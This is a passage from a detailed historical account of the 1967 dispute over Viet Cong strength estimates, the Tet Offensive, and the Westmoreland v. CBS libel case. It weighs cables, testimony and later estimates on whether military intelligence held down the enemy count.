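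Adams made the same complaint about the draft's introductory note, which said that early estimates had to rely on South Vietnamese data and that information had improved greatly in the past year. He called both statements correct but misleading. By his account, the real improvement came in late 1965 and 1966, when American troops began capturing large numbers of documents, and studies from 1966 had already produced numbers as high as the current ones or higher. If he was right, the agencies had been slow to accept evidence they already had, and the draft made their delay look like a recent discovery.

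Adams also had doubts about the figure of 118,000 regulars, in which the drafters expressed the most confidence. New documents and prisoner reports suggested that MACV had left out many small local force units. For the political organization, he wanted the estimate to state a minimum of 100,000. He complained that the draft called the organization's numbers "large" without estimating its overall size, partly because MACV's range of 75,000–85,000 left out many full-time officials. The published text gives that range as the size of the "hard core". Either the drafters added it during the last four days, or Adams did not consider a figure for the hard core an estimate of the whole organization.

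Adams had helped persuade MACV to raise its guerrilla figure from 65,000 in September to a range of 70,000–90,000, but he thought the top was still too low. He cited a captured lesson plan, almost certainly from early 1967, that mentioned 150,000 guerrillas. The plan was weak support for that number, and Adams granted that it contained a large amount of propaganda and that its wording was open to interpretation. But he was not alone in doubting the limit of 90,000. The sender of a 3 November cable from Saigon, whose identity is redacted in the declassified copy, also urged a considerable increase at the upper end.

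Adams's criticism of the supply figures shows how leaving people out of one count could distort another. The drafters had calculated the enemy's daily needs for only the regular and administrative forces, about 153,000 to 158,000 people. Food made up 80 percent of those needs. Adams pointed out that perhaps 50,000 cadres, 30,000 village guerrillas and 30,000 Assault Youths and laborers also had to eat. If these 110,000 people ate as much as soldiers, the need for food would rise by about 70 percent and the total requirement by more than half. The effect on supplies from the North would have been smaller, since the Communists got most of their food inside South Vietnam. But anyone relying on the table would have underestimated how heavily the enemy depended on the villages.

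Adams ended by calling the draft as a whole incoherent, "less than candid", timid and unwise. He wrote that its history was one of "attacks by soldiers and politicians, and retreats by intelligence officials". He believed that there were "something over half a million" Viet Cong, and that the draft's numbers had been left unadded to avoid showing this.

The charge that the draft was less than candid rests on what the drafters knew and left out, and MACV's September study of the militia is strong evidence of such an omission. The charge does not depend on Adams's total, which was less certain than he made it sound.

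### The figures for the press

While the drafters finished the estimate, military and civilian officials argued over a statement explaining the new count to reporters. Some at the CIA thought the military's draft was deceptive. Paul Walsh, of the agency's economic research office, compared it to a Potemkin village. But the CIA had already accepted a text without a number for the militia, so it was in a weak position to demand that the newspapers get one.

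In November MACV announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000, a drop of 15 percent. Westmoreland had given the President the first number in the spring. If MACV was still using the same count, the 285,000 included 39,000 political cadres, whom the new total left out. Without them the old total would have been 246,000, so removing them would account for all but 4,000 of the fall.

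MACV may instead have recalculated the previous year's figure under the new rules and reached 285,000 by coincidence. The two years' figures would then have been comparable, but MACV would have based the earlier one on data that the drafters of the estimate considered too poor for reconstructing past strength, and presented it to reporters as reliable.

In August, Abrams had worried that reporters would mistake a new method of counting for a change in enemy strength. A lower total could mislead them in the same way. Reporters who heard that 285,000 had become 242,000 would conclude that the enemy was shrinking fast, and the command had less reason to correct them than if the total had risen.

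The estimate gave the announcement some protection. An official who checked the announced figure of 242,000 against the secret estimate would have found it within the range of 223,000–248,000 that the Director of Central Intelligence had approved. Johnson, at least, knew by 14 November that Helms had considered withholding the estimate.

A week later, on 21 November, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the war had reached a point where "the end begins to come into view". He said that the enemy's guerrilla force was steadily declining and that Viet Cong units depended more and more on replacements from North Vietnam.

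The estimate's conclusions also included both of those claims about the enemy, so Westmoreland could make them without contradicting the intelligence agencies. But the agencies were less optimistic overall. In the October draft, the CIA's drafters had also concluded that the Communists could keep up a long war of attrition for at least another year.

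## Whether the lower count was wrong, and what it cost

It takes separate evidence to show that the count in SNIE 14.3-67 was too low, that it was dishonest, and that it did harm. People can sincerely believe a wrong count, and a count that nobody believes may do little harm if the officials who use it know better. People arguing about the estimate often treat proof that the figure was too low as proof of a lie, and then use the lie to explain why the Tet Offensive surprised Washington.

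### What Tet showed about numbers

The Tet Offensive began on 30 January 1968. In the first two days, according to Ford, Communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, 71 of its 242 district capitals and almost every allied airfield. General Wheeler told President Johnson a month later that the first attacks had "nearly succeeded in a dozen places". But the Communists suffered crippling losses and people in the countryside did not rise up to support them, so Ford and Moïse both regard the offensive as a Communist military defeat.

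The number of places attacked does not show how many people attacked them. MACV put the attackers at 84,000. George Allen of the CIA thought as many as 400,000 had taken part, including hamlet militia who had joined regular units. Mescall reports both figures, but neither is a good test of whether the order of battle was right. According to Allen, MACV had added up the estimated strengths of units that were already in its order of battle and that allied troops had positively identified in the fighting, so the 84,000 left out any unit MACV had never listed. Allen counted almost every Communist soldier in the country as a participant, because those who were not attacking towns were besieging the American base at Khe Sanh, blocking allied troops or raiding hamlets. His figure therefore depended on his existing estimate of total Communist strength.

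The identity of the attacking units is better evidence. At a briefing by Carver on 4 February, McNamara learned that about half of them were missing from MACV's January order of battle, which stood at about 236,000. In a cable on 20 February, Carver wrote that the order of battle left out many small sabotage units, most of the units based in cities and apparently some large units. Because many of the missing units were small, they may have had fewer than half the men. But they were full-time fighters, so arguments about elderly sentries could not justify leaving them out.

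Tet also gave the CIA evidence about the militia. In mid-February Carver told the Saigon station that he strongly suspected the secret self-defense forces, and perhaps the Assault Youths, of causing much of the trouble in the cities. By 21 February, according to Ford, the agency thought it had enough evidence to say that the enemy had used many irregulars of various types. This counts against MACV's claim that such people had no military significance, but it does not show whether there were 100,000 or 200,000 of them.

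The casualty figures were harder to interpret. CIA analysts noted on 1 March that MACV was claiming 38,600 enemy dead from an attacking force of 77,000, which was lower than MACV's other figure of 84,000 attackers. At 1.5 wounded for each man killed, 57,900 would have been wounded, bringing total casualties to 96,500, a quarter more than the number of attackers. Allen reported that in the region around Saigon, MACV listed 14,000 attackers and more than 14,800 losses. At least one of MACV's figures had to be wrong, but the error could have been in the body count as easily as in the estimate of enemy strength.

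MACV dealt with the problem by changing its bookkeeping. According to Mescall, when American troops defeated a guerrilla unit that was missing from the order of battle, MACV added the unit to the total and then subtracted it as a loss. It left surviving unlisted units out of the total until it could verify them further. Suppose the official total is 1,000 and the enemy has two unlisted units of 200 men each. If the Americans destroy one of them, the total rises to 1,200 and falls back to 1,000, and the other 200 men remain uncounted. The command could claim the casualties without admitting how many such units were left. DIA officers mockingly called this the "spring methodology", because MACV seemed to have a method for every season.

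### The conference of April 1968 and the 1969 estimate

Helms called another order-of-battle conference at CIA headquarters for early April 1968. The CIA now favored a total of 515,000 to 589,000, and the DIA wanted a figure between that and MACV's 236,000. On 18 March Lieutenant Colonel Charles Thomann, who headed the DIA's work on the subject, told Allen that "we think MACV figures are phony", but he expected his agency would have to support them anyway. Mescall writes that CIA officers then persuaded the DIA to argue for a substantial increase.

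The military command objected as it had the year before. Graham and Hamscher disputed the CIA's position in their mid-April message to Helms, and Westmoreland was still resisting counting the self-defense militia on 9 May, according to Moïse. Helms reported to the White House on 2 May that the two sides had failed to agree, and he listed the DIA with MACV as favoring the lower count. The military's range of 280,000 to 330,000 was close to the sum of all the current numbers in SNIE 14.3-67, which is 298,000 to 333,000.

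The CIA's range of 450,000 to 600,000 included 90,000 to 140,000 irregulars, for whom MACV still refused to give any number. Without them, the range would have been 360,000 to 460,000, still above the highest military figure. So in May 1968, as in May 1967, the two sides disagreed about much more than whether to count the irregulars.

In July 1969 the intelligence agencies returned to the subject in a new estimate, SNIE 14.3-69, which the CIA has since declassified. Its military figures are as of 31 March 1969.

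| Group | November 1967 estimate | July 1969 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | about 118,000 | 170,000–195,000 |
| Administrative services | at least 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
| Military total | at least 223,000–248,000 | 285,000–375,000 |
| "Hard core" of political cadres | 75,000–85,000 | 80,000–100,000 |
| Self-defense forces | no current number | 80,000–120,000 |

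The agencies thought military strength in March 1969 was about the same as in the months before Tet. If they were right, the 1967 total was at least 37,000 too low. But the 1969 figures also covered two divisions and other forces just outside South Vietnam. If those came to 40,000 men, the comparable range would be 245,000 to 335,000, which starts just below the top of the 1967 range. The figure for support troops is easier to judge. In 1969 the agencies counted 40,000 to 50,000 Viet Cong in the administrative services before adding any North Vietnamese. Adams had complained in 1967 that the figure of "at least 35,000–40,000" for all support troops hid tens of thousands of people, and he seems to have been right.

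Adding the cadres and the self-defense forces to the 1969 military total gives 445,000 to 595,000, excluding the Assault Youths. This fits the CIA's "500,000 range" of May 1967 but is not independent proof of it, because the agencies admitted that their cadre figure came from "sketchy and dated evidence" and that their figure for the self-defense forces was only a rough order of magnitude. They also thought the number of well-trained and organized guerrillas was near the lower end of the range, about 50,000, which supports MACV's doubts about the quality of these forces.

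The 1969 estimate also shows that the agencies could have handled the militia differently in 1967. It left the self-defense forces out of the military total and explained that they were part-time, poorly armed and tied to their home areas, but it still gave a number for them, with a warning about the number's quality.

General Bruce Palmer, who had been Westmoreland's deputy, wrote in 1984 that documents captured in Cambodia in May 1970 "roughly confirmed" the CIA's generally higher estimates of November 1967. As an Army general, Palmer had no obvious reason to favor the CIA, and the documents came from the enemy. But the sentence Mescall quotes from Palmer does not give the numbers in the documents or the groups they covered. Renata Adler, by contrast, argued in *Reckless Disregard*, her book on the libel trial, that the memoirs of the former Viet Cong minister Truong Nhu Tang supported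 the lower count. Adams replied that the memoirs never mention troop strength.

### The defense of the compromise

Carver was still defending the bargain in 1992. He argued that the enemy had lacked the strength to follow up the Tet attacks, so the figures agreed in Saigon had been "essentially in the right ball park". The Communists did attack again in May 1968, but after that they made almost no large assaults on major cities. This is fair evidence that their offensive forces were limited and had taken heavy losses.

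The exhaustion of the regular units is weak evidence about the total, because nobody in 1967 had claimed that village militia or party officials could mount a second offensive against the cities. The regular units would have been just as exhausted whether there were 120,000 militia or none. Carver also drew the opposite lesson at the time. In his cable of mid-February 1968, he wanted to reopen the exclusion of the militia, which he had conceded to Westmoreland five months before.

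R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis in 1967, called the agreement "a highly enlightened formulation". He thought insisting on the CIA's higher figure would have been intellectually dishonest, because the evidence was "spongy" and the method complex. He was right about the evidence, since the CIA had extrapolated from a small number of documents and did not know how many people it was counting twice. But poor evidence is a reason to print a wide range, and MACV's figures for the same groups were no better supported.

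The CIA made a different defense in its 1975 statement on Adams, claiming that the agreed figures for the military forces were all within the ranges of the Washington draft of August 1967. The statement's own table supports this for the guerrillas and the military total. But the agreed range for the administrative services, 35,000 to 40,000, overlapped the draft's 40,000 to 60,000 only at 40,000, and the agreed figure for regular forces was slightly lower than the draft's.

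Ford concludes that MACV's estimates were "much too low" and that the CIA's working analysts had been right. He was friends with several of those analysts, but also with Komer. The later evidence mostly supports him on the size of the whole Communist organization, which was probably around half a million. Troops who could fight away from home were also undercounted, but by much less. Most of the gap came from groups that the estimate left out of its total, including one for which it gave no current number.

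### Whether the command believed its figure

Westmoreland later told Thomas Cubbage, a former military intelligence officer who wrote about the lawsuit, that he had "never doubted the higher CIA numbers" for the whole Communist organization. He said he had only thought the order of battle should leave out noncombatants. This is the best argument for the command's good faith, because it means both sides could accept a total of half a million people and disagree about which of them were soldiers.

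It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the commander's deputy, Abrams, and his superior, Sharp, both wanted the estimate to omit the militia figures entirely. A commander who accepted the larger number and cared only about the definition could have let the estimate list the militia on a separate line.

The historians who have studied the dispute explain the command's behavior in four main ways.

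Wirtz argued that the organizations defined the enemy differently. That fits the quarrel over the militia in September 1967, but not the wide gap in May, before MACV had changed its definition. It also doesn't explain why MACV changed the definition when it did.

According to Moïse, Wirtz also suggested that Tet showed MACV's figures for combat forces to have been too large, an idea Moïse calls "preposterous". Graham said much the same as Wirtz to Congress in 1975. He also said privately that he had not believed the 300,000 figure, which could fit this view, though Allen took the remark to mean that the true number was higher. MACV's figure of 84,000 attackers, which seems low for what was supposed to be an all-out effort, left out the troops besieging Khe Sanh, whom Mescall puts at more than 27,000, and any attacking unit that was not in the order of battle.

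Moïse concludes that senior officers deliberately held the figures down. Most of the contemporary cables and the sworn accounts of subordinates support him. Major John Williams of the DIA later told Adams that the autumn negotiations over the political cadres had been "painful", and that "it was clear that we were double-dealing." The evidence is weaker on how far up the orders went. It also cannot show that every officer who defended the lower figure disbelieved it, since an officer could sincerely hold an opinion that suited his commander.

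In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner explains the dispute's outcome by policymakers' need for public support. Moïse finds his analysis "quite convincing", and events in Washington fit it. According to Ford, Rostow asked the CIA in September 1967 for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Helms sent one with a note protesting that it was not a true picture. By Allen's account, Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson. This shows that the White House wanted favorable intelligence, but Ford quotes no order from Johnson or Rostow to lower the enemy count. The cables demanding that the militia be removed from the count came from the command in Saigon and its superiors in Hawaii.

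Cubbage took the command's side against CBS. MACV did have real military reasons for excluding the militia, and Westmoreland and Davidson both denied that there was a ceiling. But Ford cites Cubbage's own article as reporting that Komer warned Carver in July 1967 that higher figures would cause political trouble. The command could have worried about the newspapers and still given honest numbers. That is plausible for the militia, where the military argument was respectable, but much less plausible for the support troops, because Hawkins and his subordinates swore that they had orders to cut those figures and Hawkins knew of no evidence for the cuts.

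Moïse and Rovner therefore explain more of the documents than Wirtz or Cubbage do. Their explanations are compatible, since political leaders' need for signs of progress may have led officers to hold down the count.

### What the White House knew

Several of the most senior officials in Washington knew that the official count was too low, or at least that the CIA thought so. The CIA's 1975 statement lists eight papers in which the agency gave higher figures or expressed doubts. In an August 1966 report, it warned McNamara, the Secretary of State, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Rostow that the number of irregulars might need "drastic upward revision". The agency made the list to defend itself against Adams, but it named the recipients, so it is hard to argue that the agency told nobody.

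McNamara also had his staff check the Saigon conference's figures. According to Mescall, they recalculated them on the same basis as the old order of battle and got 395,000 to 480,000. They explained that the enemy had not grown and that "the previous estimates of enemy strength were too low." McNamara later testified that he stopped arguing about the figures and argued instead that the United States was not winning. On 1 November 1967, two weeks before the estimate came out, he advised Johnson to stop bombing the North and hold American troops at 525,000, but Johnson rejected the advice.

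Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon, cabled Rostow on 28 October. He feared a leak of statistics that would make the enemy look "much stronger than ever" despite the American successes. His cable shows that he and Rostow knew of higher figures while the agencies were still finishing the estimate.

On 21 November, the day of Westmoreland's speech at the National Press Club, Rostow warned Johnson that the press might seize on the "previous underestimate" and "revive credibility gap talk". The warning makes sense only if Rostow believed the government had undercounted the enemy, and he was telling Johnson so. It does not show that either man accepted the CIA's total, because they may have thought the new estimate had corrected the mistake.

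Helms had written to Johnson a week earlier that the new strength figures were sensitive because they were "at variance with our former holdings". In the passage Ford quotes, Helms did not say that his own analysts thought the total was about half a million. In 1995 Richard Lehman, who had been a senior CIA officer at the time, recalled having the impression that Helms had discussed the matter with the President and that Johnson knew the official count might be too low. Moïse also thinks Johnson seems to have known about the problem, contrary to what the 1982 CBS broadcast implied.

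So Johnson probably knew of the dispute but may not have known its size. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, he had also discounted the CIA's "negative analyses" through much of 1967 and seized on Westmoreland's optimistic reports.

### Congress, the press and the other readers

People outside this small group were much less likely to learn the truth. In January 1967, before the bargain, Carver recommended telling Congress that friendly forces outnumbered the enemy by about four to one. That same month he told the CIA's head of analysis that the enemy total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". If the ratio used the official total, doubling that total would have cut the advantage to two to one. Ford does not record what Congress eventually heard, but a low count could make the military balance look much better.

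Newspapers reported in November 1967 that enemy strength had fallen to 242,000. Readers had to wait until 19 March 1968, seven weeks after Tet began, for *The New York Times* to report that the CIA thought the enemy had been significantly stronger than officials believed. The estimate was secret, so it could mislead the public only indirectly, by giving MACV a figure that the CIA could no longer easily object to.

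Officials who read the estimate could be misled about the CIA's view as well as the enemy's strength, even if they remembered the agency's earlier warnings. Allen said that the missing number for the militia looked like "a complete CIA back off", as if the agency had decided that its higher figure had been wrong all along. The CIA tried to limit the damage in December 1967 with a separate paper that used the agreed numbers but warned that they were too low, though this helped only people who read both the paper and the estimate.

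Johnson's informal outside advisers, known as the Wise Men, also depended on what officials told them. Carver and Wheeler gave them an optimistic briefing on 2 November 1967. On 25 March 1968, according to Mescall, Carver told them the CIA estimated enemy strength at about 600,000. The next day most of them advised Johnson to seek a way out of the war. The count was only part of the reason. They had also heard a grim account of the damage to the South Vietnamese government, and Tet had changed many minds in Washington.

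Ford believes that MACV's figures misled planners and seriously damaged the national interest. It is hard to name a decision that a better estimate would have changed, because McNamara already distrusted the count and Johnson had rejected McNamara's proposals anyway. The loss of credibility is easier to see. Major Williams recalled that at a briefing for Wheeler in Saigon in late February 1968, Westmoreland's intelligence chief announced that the enemy was finished, and the operations chief then asked for 260,000 more troops.

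### Why Washington did not expect the offensive

A correct count would not have predicted Tet, because an army can stay on the defensive or risk everything in one attack whether it has 250,000 soldiers or 500,000. To foresee the offensive, analysts had to work out what the Communist leaders intended.

The CIA's Saigon station came close to predicting the Tet offensive. Bobby Layton, who had written the first draft of SNIE 14.3-67, led a small group at the station that sent warnings to Washington on 21 November, 8 December and 19 December 1967. The group concluded from prisoner interrogations and captured documents that the enemy was preparing an all-out effort, including attacks on major cities. On 8 December they wrote that the winter-spring campaign would probably "determine the future direction of the war". Layton thought the Communists might attack with everything they had "before attrition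 renders such an attempt impossible", so the group's argument did not depend on a large enemy force.

Analysts at CIA headquarters disagreed. On 2 December they wrote that the captured documents did not show the enemy was about to change its tactics radically. On 8 December, the day of Layton's second warning, headquarters issued its own study, saying it expected the Communists to keep to their existing strategy and hang on. A week later Carver sent Layton's paper to Rostow with a note saying that it was not the CIA's considered view and that some of its assumptions looked questionable from Washington.

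Carver and many of his colleagues had thought for at least a year that MACV's count was too low, yet they still misjudged the enemy's strategy and dismissed the warning. The National Security Agency, which intercepted enemy communications, issued a general alert on 25 January, but even it could not establish the size or targets of the offensive.

The low count may still have made the warnings harder to believe. An official review after Tet said that the accepted figures on the enemy's losses and replacements, together with news of its defeats and poor morale, had "degraded our image of the enemy". General Frederick Weyand, who commanded American forces around Saigon, believed that MACV was underestimating the local Viet Cong. This belief and the pattern of enemy radio traffic convinced him that an attack was coming, and he persuaded Westmoreland to move some units back toward the capital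 before it began.

The review was incomplete. R. Jack Smith led it, and the team that went to Saigon had instructions from Helms to be "critical but not inflammatory". The reviewers attached Layton's warning of 8 December but did not mention Carver's note dismissing it. Johnson and Rostow both later quoted the warning in their books as evidence that they had seen the offensive coming.

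## The inquiries and Westmoreland v. CBS

During the Saigon conference Komer predicted that someone would leak the CIA's higher count to the press within hours. The leak came six months later, when Daniel Ellsberg, the defense analyst who went on to leak the Pentagon Papers, gave documents on the dispute to Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times*. Sheehan's article began on the front page on 19 March 1968. According to Moïse, its headline was "U.S. Undervalued Enemy's Strength Before Offensive".

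The public learned from the leak that the agencies had disagreed, but most of the evidence of how they had settled on the lower count stayed secret. It came out over the next seventeen years, first because Adams kept pursuing the matter and then because Westmoreland sued.

### Adams's complaints

On 27 May 1968 Adams filed a formal complaint with the CIA's Inspector General. According to the CIA's 1975 statement, he accused the agency of misusing its researchers and misdirecting their work, lacking the courage to advance well-documented findings on Viet Cong manpower, and being slow to correct past failures.

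The Inspector General's staff reported on 1 August and rejected the charges. Because the complaint questioned Helms's own role, he appointed a review board of senior CIA officials, chaired by his deputy, to advise him. On 1 November the review board upheld the Inspector General's findings. It also recommended sending the papers to the chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The deputy director briefed the President's board, and Adams met its executive secretary on 3 December. The CIA's management then regarded the matter as closed, though Helms invited Adams to suggest reforms.

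Adams got a hearing, and the agency also pointed out that he had argued his case in Honolulu, before the Board of National Estimates, in Saigon and in papers for the April 1968 conference. But the officials who rejected his complaint all worked for Helms, and the CIA's statement records no finding by the President's panel.

Nobody outside the CIA could check the Inspector General's reasoning either. In April 1984, a federal court in Washington let the agency withhold the report from both sides in the libel suit (Jackson, 1984, *Westmoreland v. CBS, Inc*). CIA Director William Casey had sworn that witnesses spoke to the Inspector General voluntarily, under a promise of confidentiality, and that future witnesses would be less candid if such reports were released. Judge Jackson saw little reason to suspect a cover-up, because the CIA had already given the parties some 600 other documents, totaling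 about 6,000 pages.

In December 1972 Adams tried again, this time with a memorandum accusing MACV's officers of fabricating the order of battle. The CIA forwarded it to the Army, which replied in January 1973 that it had no authority to investigate a joint headquarters. Adams also told the Inspector General's office that a senior CIA official had fabricated later statistics, but he never put that charge in writing. He left the CIA on 1 June 1973.

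### Harper's and the House committee

Adams next took his case to the public in "Vietnam Cover-up," an article published in *Harper's* in May 1975. George Crile, who later produced the CBS program, edited it for the magazine. Adams charged that military intelligence had deliberately undercounted the enemy to keep up optimism about the war, and that the CIA had given in. A House subcommittee on foreign policy printed the article in the record of one of its hearings that year.

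The CIA had its reply ready by 13 June, with copies meant for Congress. It denied Adams's claim that Helms had cabled the delegation in Saigon to accept the military's numbers: "There was no such cable." According to a covering note, Carver and "most of the still surviving warriors of the campaign" had vetted the paper. Carver had made the deal, so he was in a good position to know whether Helms had ordered it, but he also had an obvious interest in the answer. The agency also denied that its delegation had simply accepted MACV's figures. That denial is better supported, because the conference agreed on a range for the military forces that was 11,000 to 36,000 above MACV's offer.

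In late 1975 the House Select Committee on Intelligence, under Otis Pike, held hearings on how well the intelligence agencies had performed. The committee examined the dispute, which the 1967 estimate had left out. Nine years later, a lawyer for CBS confronted Westmoreland in court with a 1975 House study, as Carroll and Lombardi reported in *'75 House Study Cited v. Westy* (1984).

### "The Uncounted Enemy"

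By 1981 Crile was a producer at CBS. He proposed a documentary that would test Adams's charges by interviewing the officers Adams had identified, and the network hired Adams as a paid consultant. Work on the program took about a year and included interviews with more than 80 people. CBS broadcast the 90-minute documentary on 23 January 1982.

Mike Wallace, the narrator, opened CBS's *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982) by promising evidence of "a conscious effort, indeed a conspiracy, at the highest levels of American military intelligence". He told viewers that Westmoreland had kept McChristian's higher figures from Washington and that MACV had then altered its reports to stay under a ceiling of 300,000. Adams's research since 1975 had also led him to a new charge, that MACV had understated the number of North Vietnamese soldiers coming south during about five months before Tet.

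The officers on camera were persuasive because most were describing their own work. Richard McArthur, MACV's guerrilla analyst, recalled having no answer for an angry colonel who had reported 500 guerrillas in his province and found 250 in the official summary.

Westmoreland also gave CBS some useful evidence. He called McChristian's estimate "specious" because it counted teenagers and old men in the hamlets who had little military value. Wallace asked him why the figures would have been a political bombshell. Westmoreland replied that people in Washington "were not sophisticated enough to understand and evaluate this thing", and that the media weren't either. He conceded that he might have mentioned political reasons when he rejected the estimate, but said they were "not the fundamental thing". So he had thought about how the figures would look, though he did not admit to believing them.

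The program was weaker on who had been deceived. Wallace said that Westmoreland had kept McChristian's evidence from Congress, the President and even the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Later in the broadcast he quoted the cable of 20 August 1967 about "an image of success", but that cable had gone to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and included the higher total. Moïse thinks the program made a good case that officers had distorted the estimates, but he faults it for letting viewers believe that Johnson didn't know things he seems to have known. He also objects that CBS questioned whether the Communists had lost the Tet Offensive militarily, when by 1981 there was no serious doubt that they had.

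### The complaints about the program

Three days after the broadcast, Westmoreland denounced it at a press conference with Carver, Davidson and Bunker present. On 29 May, *TV Guide* published "Anatomy of a Smear", by Don Kowet and Sally Bedell. The article accused CBS of at least eight major errors and breaches of its own rules, according to Lichty's encyclopedia entry *Westmoreland v. CBS*.

The president of CBS News, Van Gordon Sauter, then asked a senior producer, Burton Benjamin, to investigate. Benjamin read the unedited transcripts of some 20 hours of interviews and questioned 32 people, 12 of them CBS employees (Leval, 1983, *Westmoreland v. CBS, Inc*). In *Fair Play*, his 1988 book on the affair, Benjamin called his 59-page report "sharply critical". According to Lichty's summary, he found the program "seriously flawed" and out of balance. He thought that CBS had not proved a conspiracy,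 and that the producers had coddled friendly witnesses and treated hostile ones harshly.

Sauter published his own account on 15 July. He criticized parts of the program but said CBS stood by it, and he cited Benjamin's inquiry in support without releasing the report. When Westmoreland's lawyers asked for the report, CBS argued that it was a confidential self-examination. Leval, the judge in the libel case, rejected that argument because CBS had already used the report in public to defend itself.

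A later pretrial opinion, Leval (1984), *Westmoreland v. CBS INC*, listed the most serious complaints about the editing. The table pairs four of them with evidence from the lawsuit.

| Impression the broadcast gave | What lay behind it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins called the figures that MACV took to the August 1967 conference "crap" | He was talking about older figures from the South Vietnamese | At the trial he used the same word for MACV's conference figures |
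| Hamscher served under Westmoreland | He worked for Admiral Sharp's Pacific Command and did not claim that Westmoreland had given him orders | Godding, who did lead MACV's delegation, swore that there was a limit of 300,000 |
| McChristian called Westmoreland's instructions a "falsification of the facts" | He was answering a hypothetical question, and he denied that Westmoreland had ordered him to hold down the estimate | He testified that Westmoreland held back his cable |
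| Westmoreland wrote the cable about "an image of success" | Abrams sent it while Westmoreland was away, and the producers knew this | Westmoreland sent a cable agreeing with it |

Each of these edits made the evidence against Westmoreland look more direct than it was. The edits involving Hawkins and the cable were also unnecessary. Hawkins was willing to condemn MACV's own figures, and Wallace could have quoted Abrams correctly and then added that Westmoreland agreed. The McChristian edit was worse, because he had never accused Westmoreland of setting a ceiling.

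The producers also left out denials. *Outtakes for the Defense* (Zucchino, 1985) compared the program with the unused film. Colonel Daniel Graham, one of the accused, appeared for 21 seconds. CBS cut his statement that "nobody told me there was some figure I couldn't go over or under." Crile told Benjamin that he thought Graham was lying, but viewers could not judge that for themselves. Wallace linked McChristian's departure from Saigon to his high estimates, but CBS cut McChristian's remark that he had assumed it was a normal transfer. Wallace told viewers that Adams was the network's consultant, but not that CBS was paying him.

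The program left out some material that would have helped CBS, so the editors don't seem to have simply kept everything that hurt Westmoreland. George Allen had called the CIA's surrender in 1967 "the mistake of the century", and Commander James Meacham, who served in MACV intelligence, had written to his wife at the time about lying over the figures. Moïse agrees that CBS broke the usual rules of fairness by giving so little time to those who denied any distortion, but he thinks the people who got the most time were the ones telling the truth.

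### The suit and what Westmoreland had to prove

Westmoreland sued CBS on 13 September 1982 for $120 million. He said money was not the issue and promised to give any damages to charity, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *General William Westmoreland Sues CBS for Documentary, The Uncounted Enemy*. The Capital Legal Foundation, a conservative group, represented him without charge. He filed in South Carolina, his home state, where libel law favored plaintiffs, but CBS had the case moved to the federal court in New York. Judge Pierre Leval presided, with Dan Burt as lead counsel for Westmoreland and David Boies for CBS.

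Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official who sues for libel has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Spite is neither necessary nor sufficient. A reporter who detests a general but sincerely believes a well-researched charge against him, for example, is not liable. The official has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

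Leval thought the word "malice" would mislead the jury. Jurors might punish Adams for having pursued Westmoreland for years, although holding a belief that long suggests sincerity. They might also excuse a reckless reporter who bore no grudge. After consulting both sides, he told the lawyers to refer to the defendants' "state of mind" instead.

CBS tried to end the case before trial. It argued that criticism of the highest officials should be completely immune from libel suits, that its charges were opinion, and that they were true. Judge Leval put off deciding the immunity question. He rejected the opinion argument because an accusation that a general had ordered false reports was a statement of fact. He left the question of truth to a jury because the two sides had conflicting evidence.

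CBS's best argument was that a year of research and many apparently reliable witnesses ruled out recklessness. Leval gave this great weight. He thought the complaints that CBS had interviewed the wrong people, or had set out to confirm what it already believed, were probably too weak to show actual malice. The case went forward because of the complaints about the editing. He wrote that a publisher with good evidence for a charge may still be liable if he knowingly misstates that evidence to make it look stronger. He did not decide whether CBS had done so.

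Leval planned to ask the jurors separately whether the broadcast was false, whether CBS had published it with the necessary state of mind, and whether it had injured Westmoreland. Westmoreland could collect damages only if he won on all three questions. Separate answers would have shown whether the jury thought the program was true. A single verdict for CBS would not have, because the jurors could have reached it by deciding that the program was false but an honest mistake.

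In the same courthouse, for example, another jury had just decided a suit that Ariel Sharon, the former Israeli defense minister, brought against *Time* over an article on a massacre in Lebanon. As The New York Review of Books recounted, the jury found that the magazine's statement about him was false but that *Time* had not known it was false, so Sharon got no money.

### The testimony

The trial opened on 9 October 1984. Westmoreland's lawyers spent much of their case on how CBS had made the program. They kept Crile on the stand for nine days in October, and in late November they asked him why he had not interviewed a number of senior wartime officials. Burt argued that Crile had feared these officials would contradict him (Farber, *Producer Tells CBS Jurors of Rationale on Interviews*, 1984). In January the program's film editor, Ira Klein, testified that before the broadcast he had warned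 Crile that Crile was jeopardizing the project (Randolph, *CBS Producer Reported Warned*, 1985).

The jurors also watched hours of unused film. They saw Crile repeat questions until he got an answer he seemed to like, and they heard Allen ask him, "What do you want me to say, George?" Adams was in the room for that interview, and Allen turned to him three times for help remembering. The film damaged CBS's case, but Burt's side had chosen the clips, and the jurors saw many of them before seeing the whole broadcast. CBS asked unsuccessfully for a mistrial on the ground that the clips were out of context.

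The jury never received Benjamin's report. On 13 December, the judge excluded it as largely irrelevant and full of opinion and hearsay, though he left open the possibility of admitting some of the facts in it (Leval, 1984, *Westmoreland v. CBS Inc*). Whether a network followed its own fairness rules does not establish whether its story was true.

Westmoreland told the court that he had dropped the self-defense forces because they lacked military significance and because he feared the press would misread a higher total. He could have held both reasons honestly, but the second was close to what CBS had accused him of. He also testified that he had briefed his immediate superiors on the higher figures in May 1967 with Hawkins present, but Hawkins did not remember such a meeting. Westmoreland's June messages to Admiral Sharp give his account some support, since they show he had not kept the revision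 secret from his own chain of command.

Carver was an awkward ally for Westmoreland. He defended the agreement of September 1967 as an honest compromise, and because he was a senior CIA man, his support suggested that even the other side of the dispute did not feel cheated. But the exhibits included his cables from Saigon, in which he had told Helms that MACV's officers were obviously under orders to keep the enemy count below 300,000. The lawyers questioned Carver for at least six days before the trial, and the transcript runs to more than 1,100 pages, but the cables are better evidence of what he believed in 1967 than anything he said in the 1980s.

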